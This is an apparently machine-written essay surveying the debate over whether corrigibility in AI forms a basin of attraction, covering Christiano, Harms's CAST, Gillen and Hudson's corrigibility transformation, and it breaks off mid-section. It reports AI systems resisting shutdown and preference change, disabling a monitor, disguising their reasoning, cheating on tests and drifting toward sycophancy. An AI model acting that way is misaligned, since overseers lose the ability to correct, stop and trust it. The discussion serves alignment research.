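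If the conditions were independent and each of a million dimensions had a 99.9999% chance of correction, the chance that all of them are safe would be about 37%. If each had a 99.999% chance, it would be about 1 in 22,000.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this kind of argument proves too much. It would equally imply that an AI is unlikely to stay dangerous, because a drift away from being dangerous would have to be reversed along a million dimensions. And "1 + 1 = 2" implies infinitely many statements, such as that 1 + 1 is not 3 and not 4, but nobody thinks that makes it improbable, because one proof covers them all. Shah thinks that one argument also covers all the ways of losing corrigibility, namely that an intelligent agent that wants to stay corrigible won't choose a change that would make it incorrigible. Similarly, most ways of handling a drinking glass would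 break it, but the glasses in people's houses are mostly intact because people don't handle them at random.

Byrnes accepts that a single cause can act in every dimension at once. Training does this when it reduces a network's loss, a score that measures its errors. In the simplest version, the weights $\mathbf w$ move straight down the slope of the loss $L$, and then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\,\lvert \nabla L \rvert^2 \le 0$$

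whether there are two weights or a trillion. If we could measure corrigibility and train on the measurement, Byrnes would happily agree that the system would become corrigible and stay that way. But nobody knows how to measure it, partly because it depends on why an agent acts and not only on what it does.

Christiano's argument therefore relies on the agent to monitor itself. The agent has to understand what corrigibility is, want it, and know its own workings well enough to keep it. Byrnes points out that a change to the agent can damage any of these. The agent might miss the change, or the change might weaken its desire to be corrigible or distort its concept of corrigibility. In the toy model, such a change would lower $c$ as well as raise $d$.

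Byrnes illustrates this with a story about an AI that does whatever its supervisor wants. It learns from psychology books how much the supervisor loves her best friend, and because it tends to adopt the supervisor's attitudes, it starts to care about the friend too. Then it wonders what it would do if the supervisor tried to hurt the friend, and decides that it would disobey in that one case. It is no longer corrigible, even though it made no factual mistake and never decided to change its goals. Byrnes admits that the story is made up and anthropomorphic, but thinks Christiano's argument is the same kind of story.

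Shah answers that any goal can drift in this way, including the goal of making money, so the story gives no special reason to doubt corrigibility. Shah also expects more intelligent agents to be better at keeping their goals stable. Byrnes agrees that the problem is general, but asks whether AI will become smart enough to keep its goals stable before it becomes smart enough to be dangerous if they drift. Making AI more capable brings both points closer and doesn't obviously change which comes first.

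Another participant observed that the dimensions aren't independent, because learning and self-modification are likely to change an agent in relatively few of the possible directions. One could also "prove" that valleys don't exist by multiplying probabilities over every compass direction. Byrnes replied that every insight an AI might have in its lifetime is a different change, so there are still a great many directions.

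Another participant separated two claims that both sides had been treating as one: that a fully corrigible agent will stay corrigible, and that a partly corrigible agent will help its developers make it fully corrigible. The first could be true even if most of the points where developers are likely to start don't lead to full corrigibility. Shah found the first claim more obvious than the second, but saw no reason to expect developers to get corrigibility wrong in many unrelated ways.

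The number of dimensions matters less than whether one cause acts on all of them. Shah argues for such a cause when the agent foresees and chooses the change. The argument is much weaker when the change is a side effect of learning something, because an agent can't refuse an idea before having it.

### Would it survive greater intelligence?

Christiano credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, with introducing the idea of corrigibility, but Yudkowsky is far less hopeful that training can produce a lasting form of it. Christiano believes Yudkowsky wrote *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital. The entry describes the aim as an AI that sees itself as its programmers see it: unfinished, possibly flawed in ways it can't detect, and in need of outside correction.

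Making an AI uncertain about its goal isn't enough to make it corrigible. If it knows that the answer is in its programmers' heads, it may extract all it can from them, taking the programmers apart if necessary, and then act on the result without listening to them any further. But the right kind of humility might have a core so simple that aliens building an AI would arrive at the same principle. People could then write that principle down and check it.

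Arbital warns that an AI that has only learned the principle from examples might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme or unforeseen ways when it reconsiders the principle with greater intelligence. Developers can hardly test for this beforehand. In terms of basins, greater intelligence changes the conditions rather than disturbing the state. Testing that a weak system returns after many kinds of disturbance shows that it has an attractor now, but not that the attractor will still exist when the system is much smarter.

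Christiano expects the principle to shape how the AI reasons, because people would have supervised the individual steps of its reasoning. In Yudkowsky's scenario, by contrast, the AI holds the principle as an explicit idea that it can reconsider. Christiano concedes that learned corrigibility does not protect against failures of the learning itself, which might occur in situations unlike those in training.

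Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the question in the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"* argues that training is likely to produce a brittle substitute for corrigibility that looks right in training but leads the AI in a slightly wrong direction. It also argues that corrigibility conflicts with what makes an AI good at solving problems, because a capable AI finds ways around obstacles, including its programmers' restrictions.

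Their other evidence comes from attempts to describe a simple corrigible agent mathematically. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the same material, considers an AI with two ways of scoring outcomes. It uses $U_1$, which rewards following instructions, unless someone presses a button, which switches it to $U_2$, which rewards shutting down cleanly. If the AI expects to score 10 by carrying on and 12 by shutting down, it gains by frightening the user into pressing the button. The designers can rescale $U_2$ so that shutting down also scores 10, which makes the AI indifferent. But if a setback then lowered the expected score for carrying on to 8, the AI would again have a reason to get the button pressed, and if that score rose to 11, it would have a reason to prevent anyone from pressing it.

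This agent depends on balanced incentives, and any change in its prospects upsets the balance. Christiano specifically rejects such designs. The agent he has in mind turns off because its overseer wants it to, so it doesn't need to keep two scores equal. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude more broadly from the failures that a mind open to correction has no natural form. But they also write that researchers have put very little effort into the problem, which limits what we can conclude from a few failed workshops.

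Experiments on current models haven't resolved this. Yudkowsky and Soares see a 2024 result in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences as what they had expected. A commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, a post based on their material, objects that such results tend to match the prediction less well on closer study. For instance, Palisade Research reported that AI models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, but when the researcher Neel Nanda investigated, the models appeared to be confused about what they were supposed to do. The two explanations imply opposite trends as models improve, since confusion should decrease while a real drive to keep one's goals should grow.

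### Do human values have a basin?

In the toy model, $d$ measures how far the AI is from its overseer, so $d$ could stay small even if the overseer wanted terrible things. Wei Dai, who had found Christiano's argument persuasive, raised this problem in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022).

An overseer's present values may differ from those they would hold after careful thought. Dai's examples include giving too much weight to a contemporary religion or ideology, and refusing to listen to arguments against one's moral beliefs. Powerful people often prefer advisers who agree with them. People may also make innocent mistakes in new situations, such as when an AI has optimized a message to persuade them. Viewed as a single agent, the overseer and the AI also start with distorted values, and Christiano's argument does not show that this agent will correct them.

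So a corrigible AI is safe in the long run only if human values have a basin of attraction of their own. But if they do, an AI that tried to learn human values directly could also start with a slightly wrong version and converge on the right one. Developers wouldn't need to get either approach exactly right, so Christiano would lose a major reason for preferring corrigibility.

One commenter thought this overlooked a structural difference. Errors accumulate when each AI copies its goals from the one before it, but each corrigible AI in a series refers back to the same overseer, so it need not inherit earlier errors. This is the case $c = 1$ in the toy model, where the error stays at 0.1 however many redesigns there are. That is a good reason to expect less drift between the AI and its overseer, but it assumes that the overseer doesn't change.

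Over several generations, there will be more than one overseer. Another comment on Dai's post describes the process as a feedback loop in which people correct the AI and the AI helps to shape the society in which people form their opinions. It would be very surprising if such a loop had only one stable outcome. Each step might seem reasonable to the people living at the time, yet the result might be one that people today would reject. The commenter gives the example of people who have chosen to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains all day and have no complaints.

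Another reply was that corrigibility at least avoids locking in a wrong answer, while an AI that learned human values directly might permanently commit to its best guess. Dai doubted this because an overseer who dislikes criticism could use an obedient AI to lock in bad values. If the AI had instead learned the overseer's values, developers might be able to inspect them, find the dislike of criticism, and do something about it.

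One commenter suggested there might be a basin that is very thick along some dimensions and very thin along others. It is harder to be badly wrong about broad principles of learning and reasoning than about particular moral questions, and people can see which principles work in practice. If an AI started close enough to people and looked for mistakes in its own reasoning roughly as they do, it might remove mistakes faster than it introduced them, which is the condition $e/c < R$. The commenter expected a broad basin only if people are "appropriately careful".

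Dai thought it unlikely that they would be. Dai estimated that, at a generous count, three people in the world were then working full-time on how to reason about philosophy, or about what people want their own values to become, in relation to AI risk. Unless that changed, humanity would be relying on the basin happening to be thick in every dimension.

It is also unclear what the "true" values at the centre of this basin are. One commenter replied that we can only identify them as whatever people converge on when they reflect in the way they most endorse. True values would then be at an attractor by definition, but it would remain an open question whether reflection converges at all. We could partly test this, as the commenter proposed, by surveying people before and after a retreat devoted to moral reflection to see whether their conclusions depend on the views they arrived with. If similar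 people ended up far apart, there would be several attractors, or none.

### What an AI would have to know

Roger Dearnaley is more optimistic. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024) argues that any sufficiently capable AI that starts close enough to human values will converge on them, because it can work out, or learn from the alignment literature, that it ought to study and adopt those values. Dearnaley tries to measure the basin by listing what an AI would have to understand and accept for this to happen.

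It has three core requirements:

- The AI must be willing to change whatever it uses to rank outcomes, and must go on being willing after many changes. It can't use its present ranking to judge a replacement, because the present ranking will always favour itself.
- The changes must aim at what people want. The AI has to know that people would like it to be aligned, which is fairly obvious, and it has to care.
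- Repeated changes must make net progress, and must not carry the AI out of the basin before it arrives. The AI and the people working with it therefore have to be good enough at research to complete a large and difficult scientific project.

In the toy model, willingness and care make $c$ positive, and competence determines whether $e/c$ is below $R$. So a well-meaning AI that isn't yet very capable may be outside the basin, because it adds errors faster than it can remove them.

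Dearnaley then sets out, in small steps, the argument that would have to convince the AI. The AI should recognize that it is a finite part of a larger world and therefore makes mistakes, and that a better-informed version of itself would choose differently. In the key step, Dearnaley argues that living things get their purposes from evolution and objects get theirs from whoever made them. A spider's web, for example, is for catching the spider's food. An AI is an object that people made, so its purpose is what its makers intended, or what they should have intended if they made a mistake.

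Dearnaley expects this step to be hard for AI systems that learned how to act from human writing. They would tend to think of themselves as people with interests of their own, but people have interests because they evolved. Developers would need to stress this difference between people and AI systems in training. They could also question a model about each step to check whether it understands the argument well enough to be in the basin.

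Such questions would test an AI's knowledge but not its motives. An AI could accept everything in the list, including that its makers built it for a purpose, and still have no wish to fulfil that purpose. Dearnaley acknowledges that the AI must already care about doing so, and that this is the respect in which it must start out approximately aligned. The list therefore shows how much an AI that cares must know to converge. It doesn't show how easily training could produce such an AI, or how far off its caring could be before the process fails.

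### A mistake in the target

A commenter in a later exchange with Dearnaley argued that a system like this corrects mistakes about what its goal involves, but not a mistake in the goal itself. Suppose developers try to give an AI the goal of promoting human flourishing. If they succeed, the AI may be unsure what flourishing consists of, but it will study the question and improve. If training instead gives it a slightly different goal, which the commenter calls "human schmourishing", it will study that just as carefully, get better at pursuing the wrong thing, and resist anyone who tries to change the goal.

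We can split the toy model's error to show this. Let $k$ be the error in what the AI believes about its target, and $g$ the error in the target itself:

$$k_{t+1} = (1-c)\,k_t + e, \qquad g_{t+1} = g_t$$

The basin has width only in the direction of $k$, because the AI's own efforts reduce $k$ and leave $g$ where training put it. A system that starts with $k = 0.2$ and $g = 0.2$ could, with good enough research, bring $k$ close to zero. It would then seem to itself to have converged, though $g$ would still be 0.2.

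Christiano's proposal is meant to avoid this by giving the agent an unusual goal. A corrigible agent tries to do what its overseer wants, and the overseer wants the agent fixed, so almost any error outside that goal counts as an error in the agent's beliefs. But training has to instill that goal too, and it might instill something close to it instead. Byrnes gives the example of an agent whose goal is always to do what its overseer wants, except that it doesn't want to cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. The exception will probably never matter, so the agent seems more than 99.9% corrigible. But it will resist any attempt to remove the exception, because removing it would make the frogs less safe.

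Shah's intuition was that an agent with a 95% correct definition of corrigibility would help its developers reach 100%. The frog example doesn't refute this, because "95% correct" could mean many things, and an agent with a vague but sincere wish to be correctable might well help. But it does show that similarity in behaviour is the wrong measure of how close an agent is to being corrigible. Two agents could depart from fully corrigible behaviour equally rarely, even though one would welcome correction and the other would prevent it. Byrnes thought it would be very useful to find a definition of "95% corrigible" that makes Shah's claim true.

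One defence is that even imperfect corrigibility might be enough to restrain an agent. An agent with a flawed idea of corrigibility might notice that it could be more helpful with more power, but that idea would also rule out seizing power. The agent would then avoid the extreme situations in which the flaw would do real harm. This works if the flaw is not in the part that rules out seizing power.

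Developers may struggle to find the flaw. Training teaches an AI to do what human raters recognize as corrigible, but another critic observes that raters don't understand the concept well themselves. Their mistakes would then enter both the training data and the tests. Greater capability would make the AI incorrigible in exactly the ways the raters can't see. Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) develops a related criticism, partly in response to Max Harms's plan to make corrigibility an AI's only goal.

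Dearnaley accepts that the target needs a good definition, but thinks it could be short, more like a research project's mission statement than a full account of human values. Dearnaley would not choose corrigibility as the mission. If a few billionaires, the United States government and the Chinese Communist Party each had a powerful AI that obeyed only them, the AIs would have little reason to defuse conflicts between their overseers. An AI that aimed at the values of people in general would have such a reason, though it would also have more ways to get its target wrong.

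Correcting $g$ takes something outside the agent's own goals. Byrnes suggests a separate monitor that never changes and can block changes to the rest of the system. An old copy of the AI could also serve, if developers run it from time to time to inspect its successor and roll back any changes it judges harmful. Because the copy still has the original goals, it would catch later drift, but not an error that was already there when developers made the copy.

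## Harms's plan to make corrigibility the only goal, and its revision

Christiano expects an agent to be corrigible because its overseer wants it to be. In 2024 Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed making corrigibility the agent's only goal, in a plan called Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST). Harms expects training to miss this target at first, and counts on the resulting agent to help its developers correct the error. In 2025 he withdrew part of the argument for it.

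### Why every other goal has to go

In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a recorded exchange with Jeremy Gillen, Harms describes corrigible agents as "robustly operating to keep their human principal driving the situation". Almost any other goal works against keeping the human in control. For example, an AI with the goal of curing cancer has a reason to stay switched on and to keep that goal.

Adding corrigibility to such a goal doesn't remove the conflict. If developers train an AI to be equally corrigible and ethical, it will probably learn only a crude version of ethics, and it may then deceive them to protect that version. Under CAST, developers train the AI only to be corrigible and give it everything else they want as instructions. They can tell it to be helpful and harmless to customers, and later withdraw that instruction.

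*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) uses examples meant for training to explain why an agent that cares only about being correctable would still do work. An agent told to draw cats treats the order as correcting its mistake of not drawing them. If it ignored even one order, its overseer would have less power to correct it. An agent told to throw away the food in a pantry fails if it gives the good cans to a food bank, because it is then pursuing a goal other than corrigibility. An agent also fails if it refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust.

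A purely corrigible AI is therefore no safer than the person in charge of it. If its overseer asks for a bioweapon, Harms thinks the AI should check repeatedly that the overseer understands the consequences, and then build it. He thinks the plan will fail unless the overseer is wise and hard to corrupt.

### Why a near miss might be repairable

Harms pictures the possible goals of an AI as a landscape, and training as tossing a marble onto it. Most of the landscape is flat, so the marble stays where it lands. An AI that wants paperclips also wants to keep wanting them, and the same is true of one that wants 60% paperclips and 40% staples. Human values are a tiny spot in the flat area, so a marble that just misses them won't roll toward them.

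Corrigibility is a simpler idea, so it should be easier to achieve, and Harms argues that nearly corrigible agents tend to become more corrigible. For example, an agent might accept correction from wise adults but not from less competent ones. A wise overseer could still remove that exception.

The state here is the agent's goals, and the rule of change is how its developers repair them. The developers give the agent gradually less familiar tasks, look for the smallest signs of incorrigible behaviour, and train the agent on what they find. Later the agent helps, for example by proposing tests for a copy of itself that hasn't been told about them.

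Harms thinks Christiano's agent is less safe because it is corrigible only as a consequence of following its overseer's preferences. Suppose it overrates how much people want to be happy. Telling them about the flaw would be corrigible, and they would want to know. But it would also lead them to build a successor that makes people less happy, and because of the flaw, the agent would think they don't want that. It is unclear whether the agent would tell them. An agent whose only goal is corrigibility would have no such reason to keep the flaw from them.

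Gillen notes that Harms's version of corrigibility drops the central idea of MIRI's original version, an AI that understands it may be flawed. Harms's agent leaves its successor's goals alone only because the overseer wants it to, which gives it a reason to let the overseer make certain mistakes. To prevent this, Harms relies on the agent having a strict aversion to manipulating people.

From the start, Harms was unsure how wide the basin around corrigibility was, or whether it existed. An AI that is learning to be competent also learns to protect itself, for instance by sheltering its circuits from an electromagnetic pulse. It might also learn to protect its goals from its developers. If that tendency is strong enough, corrigibility is more like a hilltop than a basin, and training pushes the AI away from it. Harms knew of no published experiment that had demonstrated this effect.

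Potham and Harms present the basin as a hypothesis. They propose training models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion weights to be corrigible, then checking whether they stay corrigible through further training and long use. In October 2025 Harms told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that essentially no empirical work had followed. He also called the plan "extremely dangerous" and said that slowing AI research would be much wiser.

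### A formula with a minus sign

Harms had also tried to define the overseer's power mathematically, so that an AI could maximize it. The definition was meant to measure how much a person's actions affect whether they get what they value.

A person who holds values A could act on A or on values B. Both outcomes are scored by B. Power is the score when the person acts on B minus the score when they act on A, averaged over many random pairs of values. If the person's actions make no difference, the two scores are equal and the power is zero.

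The subtraction creates a perverse incentive. Suppose there are only two possible sets of values, and A and B are each equally likely to be either one. A world made to suit one set is worth 10 by that set and 0 by the other, and a ruined world is worth −100 by both. An AI that always does what the person's actions call for scores 10 when A and B differ and 0 when they are the same, an average of 5.

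Another AI might first check whether people are acting on their real values, then obey them if they aren't and ruin the world if they are. When A and B differ, it scores 10 in the B case, and subtracting the -100 from the ruined A case brings the total to 110. When A and B are the same, both cases are ruined and the scores cancel to 0. Its average is 55, eleven times the obedient AI's score. Since people usually do act on their real values, this AI would ruin the actual world.

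Harms found the error while working on a toy problem that another researcher had asked about, and says that nobody else who read the work seems to have noticed it. The obvious repair is to drop the subtraction, which gives the obedient AI in the example an average of 10 and the destructive one −45. But when an order is ambiguous, the repaired formula favours actions that would serve most sets of values, which could include gathering power until the order becomes clear. Harms decided to stop using the formula but keep it as a warning.

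The mistake does not affect the informal argument for a basin. But it weakens one way of getting an AI into the basin, because Potham and Harms had suggested using a formal measure of this kind as the reward in training.

### Two meanings of "near"

Harms next revised his account of the basin itself, and he credits Gillen for the change. He had been placing agents on an imaginary map according to how corrigible they are, so a near miss was an agent close to full corrigibility on that map.

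Developers can move an agent across that map only indirectly, by changing its weights, its training data or its architecture (the network's overall design). The size of such a change doesn't reliably match how far the agent moves on the map. A tiny change to the weights might destroy an agent's corrigibility, and even a small gain in corrigibility might require a huge change to the weights.

Harms asks us to suppose that no neural network can be perfectly corrigible, though some can come very close. Such a network might be hard to make less corrigible and eager to report its flaws, so it would seem to be well inside the basin. Yet making it perfectly corrigible would mean building an almost entirely new kind of mind, which no series of small adjustments could produce. The network would welcome this last correction, whereas Byrnes's agent that is fond of frogs would resist its own.

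A made-up example with a single design setting shows what can go wrong. Suppose an agent resists correction 5% of the time when the setting is at 1, never when it is at 9, and more than half the time at most points in between. Developers who start at 1, make small changes and keep only those that reduce resistance will stay there. To reach 9, they have to jump. If only settings within 0.5 of 9 are safe, and jumps aimed at 9 miss by a standard deviation of 1, then 38% of jumps succeed and the other 62% turn a nearly corrigible agent into a much worse one.

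In the argument for CAST, the basin is a region of goals, but the changes happen to an AI's weights and design. Biologists don't face this problem in the same form, because gene regulation changes the same quantities that define a cell's basin.

Small steps might always be enough, but Harms calls that "a significant additional assumption". The process he had described involves large, deliberate redesigns, which he now thinks have a big chance of knocking the agent out of the basin.

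One commenter didn't find this decisive. The commenter said that developers making a large change would have to be careful to land in the basin again, and that they might not need large changes if they wanted only a moderately capable AI, such as one for biotechnology research. Another participant asked how developers would know whether they had landed in the basin.

The first commenter was more worried about sycophancy. If a slightly sycophantic answer earns a little more reward than a corrigible one, each round of training makes the agent more sycophantic. In the previous section's toy calculation, $c$, the share of error corrected, would then be negative, so the error would grow even if redesigns added no new error. The commenter guessed that this was the more likely outcome of ordinary training.

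### A ship tested on a lake

Harms's remaining revision is that developers will stop receiving useful feedback long before the agent is reliably corrigible. An engineer can tinker with a grinding engine until the noise stops, but the fault may still be there. Normally the engineer finds out by using the engine, but finding out that way with a very powerful AI could be catastrophic.

Gillen, who had helped persuade Harms of this, made the full argument in December 2025 in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. The essay gives the example of someone who has to build a cargo ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Nobody has built such a ship before, and the builder can test it only on a lake.

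The early faults, such as leaking, dragging or tipping when loaded badly, are easy, and the builder fixes each one until the ship passes every test on the lake. A ship with only these fixes will be lost at sea, because most of the difficulty lies in what the lake can't show: the force of ocean waves, salt, rust, collisions and human error. The builder has to estimate the greatest stress a storm could cause, calculate how strong each part must be, and test the parts separately.

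Gillen compares the lake to an AI that has little control over its situation and hasn't thought much about improving itself, and the storm to the same AI after it has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself, and thought hard about why it acts as it does. This distribution shift can bring out goals that had no effect before.

Gillen illustrates this with people. One person may have an ambition that they never think about until it comes within reach. Another may behave well out of habit, then examine the habit and drop it. A third may ask themselves what a mentor would say, but only while they believe the mentor knows more than they do. All three can change in these ways without having deceived anyone beforehand.

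AI developers are worse off than the shipbuilder in that their easiest fix for bad behaviour may also remove their evidence of the problem. Adding examples of the behaviour to the training data and training against them reliably removes it, but may leave the cause in place and teach the model to pass the test. Gillen describes this as iteration running out of fuel.

We can restate the argument by splitting the error in the toy calculation into a part $u$ that developers can detect and a part $h$ that they can't:

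$$u_{t+1} = (1-c)\,u_t + e_u, \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t + e_h$$

For hidden errors, $c$ is zero. As before, each redesign adds a total error of 0.1, and the agent stops cooperating once $u + h$ reaches 0.3. The agent starts with the error from one redesign. In the last row of the table, which adds Gillen's point about training, no error begins hidden, but a tenth of the error developers think they have removed only moves from $u$ to $h$.

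| New errors | Share of visible error corrected | Visible error settles at | Total reaches 0.3 at redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visible | Half | 0.20 | Never |
| A fifth hidden | Half | 0.16 | 7 |
| A fifth hidden | All | 0.08 | 10 |
| A tenth hidden | Half | 0.18 | 12 |
| All visible, but a tenth of corrections only hide the error | Half | 0.20 | 12 |

If hidden errors keep arising at any steady rate, there is no attractor, however well the developers correct the errors they can see. Correcting visible errors perfectly only delays the failure from the seventh redesign to the tenth. The developers also get no warning. In the second row, the visible error levels off at 0.16, which is lower than the 0.20 in the only safe case.

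The calculation assumes that hidden errors add up gradually, which is more favorable than Gillen's scenario, where they may have no effect until the distribution shift and then all matter at once.

### Would the AI notice first?

A commenter on Gillen's post asked why there couldn't be a middle period in which the AI, entering unfamiliar conditions, notices that something in itself is going wrong but still wants to help. It might then tell its developers, which would reveal some hidden errors in time to correct them.

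Gillen agreed that it could happen, but expected most changes to be too abrupt for a warning. People who realize they don't endorse a habit usually realize it all at once, without a long period of doubt in which they could warn someone. The mentor case is more gradual, because an AI might notice that it is overtaking its overseer and feel obliged to say so.

The commenter replied that people often keep a habit for years after they stop endorsing it, and that people who lose their religion tend to do so in stages. Gillen accepted the comparison. The developers would be like a pastor who tries to catch a believer's doubts early, and pastors sometimes succeed. But Gillen added that each stage can begin with a slow build-up that the person doesn't acknowledge and end in a crisis and rapid change. An AI doing AI research would also have more ways to change itself than a person does.

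The real disagreement was about whether the AI has a corrigible motive underneath. The commenter then asked whether Gillen was assuming that it has none, so that understanding itself better would lead it to reject correction. Gillen called this closer to a conclusion than a premise, because many different motives would pass every test that developers can run, and only some of them are corrigible. A middle period helps if training usually produces a sound motive with some flaws around it, but much less if the motive is only a good imitation.

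Gillen also gives the argument for improving every part of the process. Researchers could learn to read a model's internal workings well enough to catch some faults that don't show in behaviour, and get better at predicting how training affects behaviour in new situations. In the table, halving the share of hidden errors delays the failure from the seventh redesign to the twelfth, which might be long enough if the developers plan to stop at the tenth. Gillen agrees that this work improves the odds, but expects the benefit to level off quickly.

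How quickly this happens depends on how many serious faults could pass every test. Gillen has tried to list them for several theories of how an advanced AI might work, and concludes that this route is "near guaranteed to fail". But the list rests on guesses about machines that don't exist, and Gillen concedes that someone looking for faults may think up many implausible ones.

Another commenter thought the ship was a better example for the other side. Engineers can put scratched and bolted joints in warm seawater, produce ten years of rust in about a month, and test the joints' strength against the calculated force of a freak wave. This works because they know rust is the danger and can measure how much warmth speeds it up. Nobody yet has comparable knowledge of what ten research projects would do to an AI's motives, and Gillen's argument is about that missing knowledge.

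Harms himself had resisted the strongest version of this pessimism. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, was sure that developers couldn't reach full corrigibility by trial and error. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms agrees that they would probably fail but denies that anyone can know it. He imagines an AI equivalent to a thousand fast and very clever people, which thinks in readable text under the eyes of a highly cautious team. He puts the chance of ruin at 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception, and 70% from confusion about what corrigibility is. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

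$$0.75 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 11\%$$

Harms offers this as exploratory thinking. The dangers may well not be independent, since people who are confused about corrigibility are also easier to deceive.

Harms hoped, among other things, that a roughly corrigible AI would search its own mind for schemes and report them. Wentworth answered that training can reward only *reports* that sound like the result of such a search. Inventing these reports may be easier than searching, much as people settle on an answer and then make up reasoning to support it. Harms compared this objection to doubting that a student understands algebra even after she has passed harder and harder tests with the teacher out of the room. Wentworth replied that people who measure something easy in place of something hard are usually not measuring what they think they are.

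### Better than the alternatives?

Harms still thinks corrigibility is the best target for anyone who insists on building such a system. It is simpler than human values, so training has less to get exactly right. Developers might also recover from a near miss at corrigibility, while a near miss at goodness could be a catastrophe. His revisions weaken the claim that recovery is likely, but they don't offer any way to recover from a near miss at the alternatives.

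*Corrigibility Scales To Value Alignment* (2026) defends CAST on these grounds. It treats Gillen's argument as evidence that alignment is hard in general, which doesn't favour any other goal over corrigibility. It also answers Harms's own worry that an overseer couldn't check a superintelligence's plans, just as a preschooler couldn't check an adult's. It replies that a preschooler would do no better at training an AI to share their values or at writing rules for it.

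A commenter objected that calling CAST the best of several bad options is a much weaker claim than Harms's original one, that it had a good chance of working. The same commenter doubted that a corrigible AI would grow into one with its overseer's values, as the post predicts. A corrigible AI does what the overseer *means*, which can differ from what the overseer would *want* on reflection. If it warns that the overseer will regret an order, and the overseer insists, it carries out the order.

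Others want limits on corrigibility. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* (2026) calls human oversight a "bandaid" and argues that accepting every correction is not enough to make a highly capable AI safe. Its human author wrote it with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and tells readers to decide for themselves whether that suggests motivated reasoning.

None of this settles whether the basin exists. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent with a settled goal has a reason to avoid human intervention, whatever the goal is, and treats Christiano's basin as a force in exactly the opposite direction. It finds that "no result currently adjudicates" between the two. Unlike Christiano, it describes the basin as the result of training that rewards deference and punishes avoiding shutdown. This claim about how training changes weights could be true even if an agent's own wish to be corrected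 is weak.

### A goal built to accept changes

The alternative to relying on a basin is to specify a goal that makes accepting correction the best choice from the outset. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) shows how to convert almost any goal into such a goal.

Hudson's example is an AI that has to reach a target on a grid. The direct route crosses a tile that may send a request to shut down. A button elsewhere disables the tile. Suppose the AI expects to score 10 for going directly and refusing any request, 8 for making the detour to press the button, and 5 for going directly and accepting requests. It will go directly and refuse. If its designers forbid refusal, it will press the button, because 8 is more than 5. If they reward it for shutting down, it may wait at the tile until a request comes.

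Hudson's method begins by giving the AI a way to refuse requests that costs nothing. Pressing the button is then a waste of time. Next, the AI predicts how well each action would serve its original goal *if it refused all requests*. Its reward is that prediction, whether or not it actually refuses, plus a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting:

$$\text{reward} = Q(\text{action, refusing}) + \delta \ \text{ if it accepts}$$

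Here $Q$ is the predicted score. With $\delta = 0.1$, taking the direct route and accepting shutdown scores 10.1, taking the direct route and refusing shutdown scores 10, and taking the detour scores at most 8.1. So the AI takes the direct route and shuts down if asked.

The AI must also care only about the reward for its present choice, because otherwise it would have a reason to protect its future rewards. The reward arrives after the AI chooses an action and before it carries the action out, so the action can't change the reward.

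The design that Yudkowsky and Soares criticized stopped working whenever the AI's prospects changed. In Hudson's version, the values of accepting and refusing are always based on the same prediction, so accepting is worth $\delta$ more than refusing whatever the AI's prospects. This version has a loophole if the AI can block requests in some way that carries no penalty, because the AI then has no reason to avoid doing so.

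Hudson proves that an AI with the converted goal accepts changes to that goal, and that it performs as well as an AI with the original goal until someone requests a change. The proof covers any goal that doesn't value its own preservation for its own sake. An extension penalizes the AI for creating successors that wouldn't accept such changes, but it assumes a known list of the actions that would create them.

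*Corrigibility Transformation* appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, with experiments on three language models. Hudson gave them programming tasks they could pass only by cheating, and told them a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models' goal was only to pass and they knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the instructions described the converted goal, the figure fell to 1%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%.

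The models still tried to cheat in about 92% of cases. This was intended, because the method changes how an AI responds to correction but not the rest of its goal. But the models were following a written description of the goal. Hudson expects training to instil it more robustly but hasn't tested this yet.

In the toy calculation, the construction removes the limit $R$ for errors in the original goal. However wrong that goal is, the AI has no reason to resist a change to it, so developers don't have to start with a goal close to the right one. The limit remains for errors in the added part. If training produces something that only resembles Hudson's reward, the proof no longer applies, except for certain errors that leave the reward's timing intact. With those errors, the AI still has no reason to tamper with its own goal.

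Gillen's problem also remains, because even if an AI accepts every correction, its developers can correct only what they know to correct. Hudson warns that such an AI could do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

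## How far an aligned model's weights can move before it becomes unsafe

Harms came to doubt the corrigibility basin partly because a tiny change to a network's weights might cause a large change in its behaviour. Nobody has measured this for corrigibility. Researchers have measured it for a simpler property, refusing harmful requests, by testing how far the weights of real models can move before refusal fails. They have also studied how later training affects refusal, which matters more for whether refusal has a basin of attraction.

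### A flat region with a sharp edge

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random changes to the weights of four openly available chat models, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. If $\theta$ is the original list of weights and $\hat d$ is a random direction, they measured

$$f(\alpha) = S(\theta + \alpha\,\hat d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and $S$ is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that the altered model doesn't refuse. Because $\hat d$ is scaled separately for each layer of the network, $\alpha = 0.1$ changes every layer by a tenth of its own size. The requests were 80 prompts from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase.

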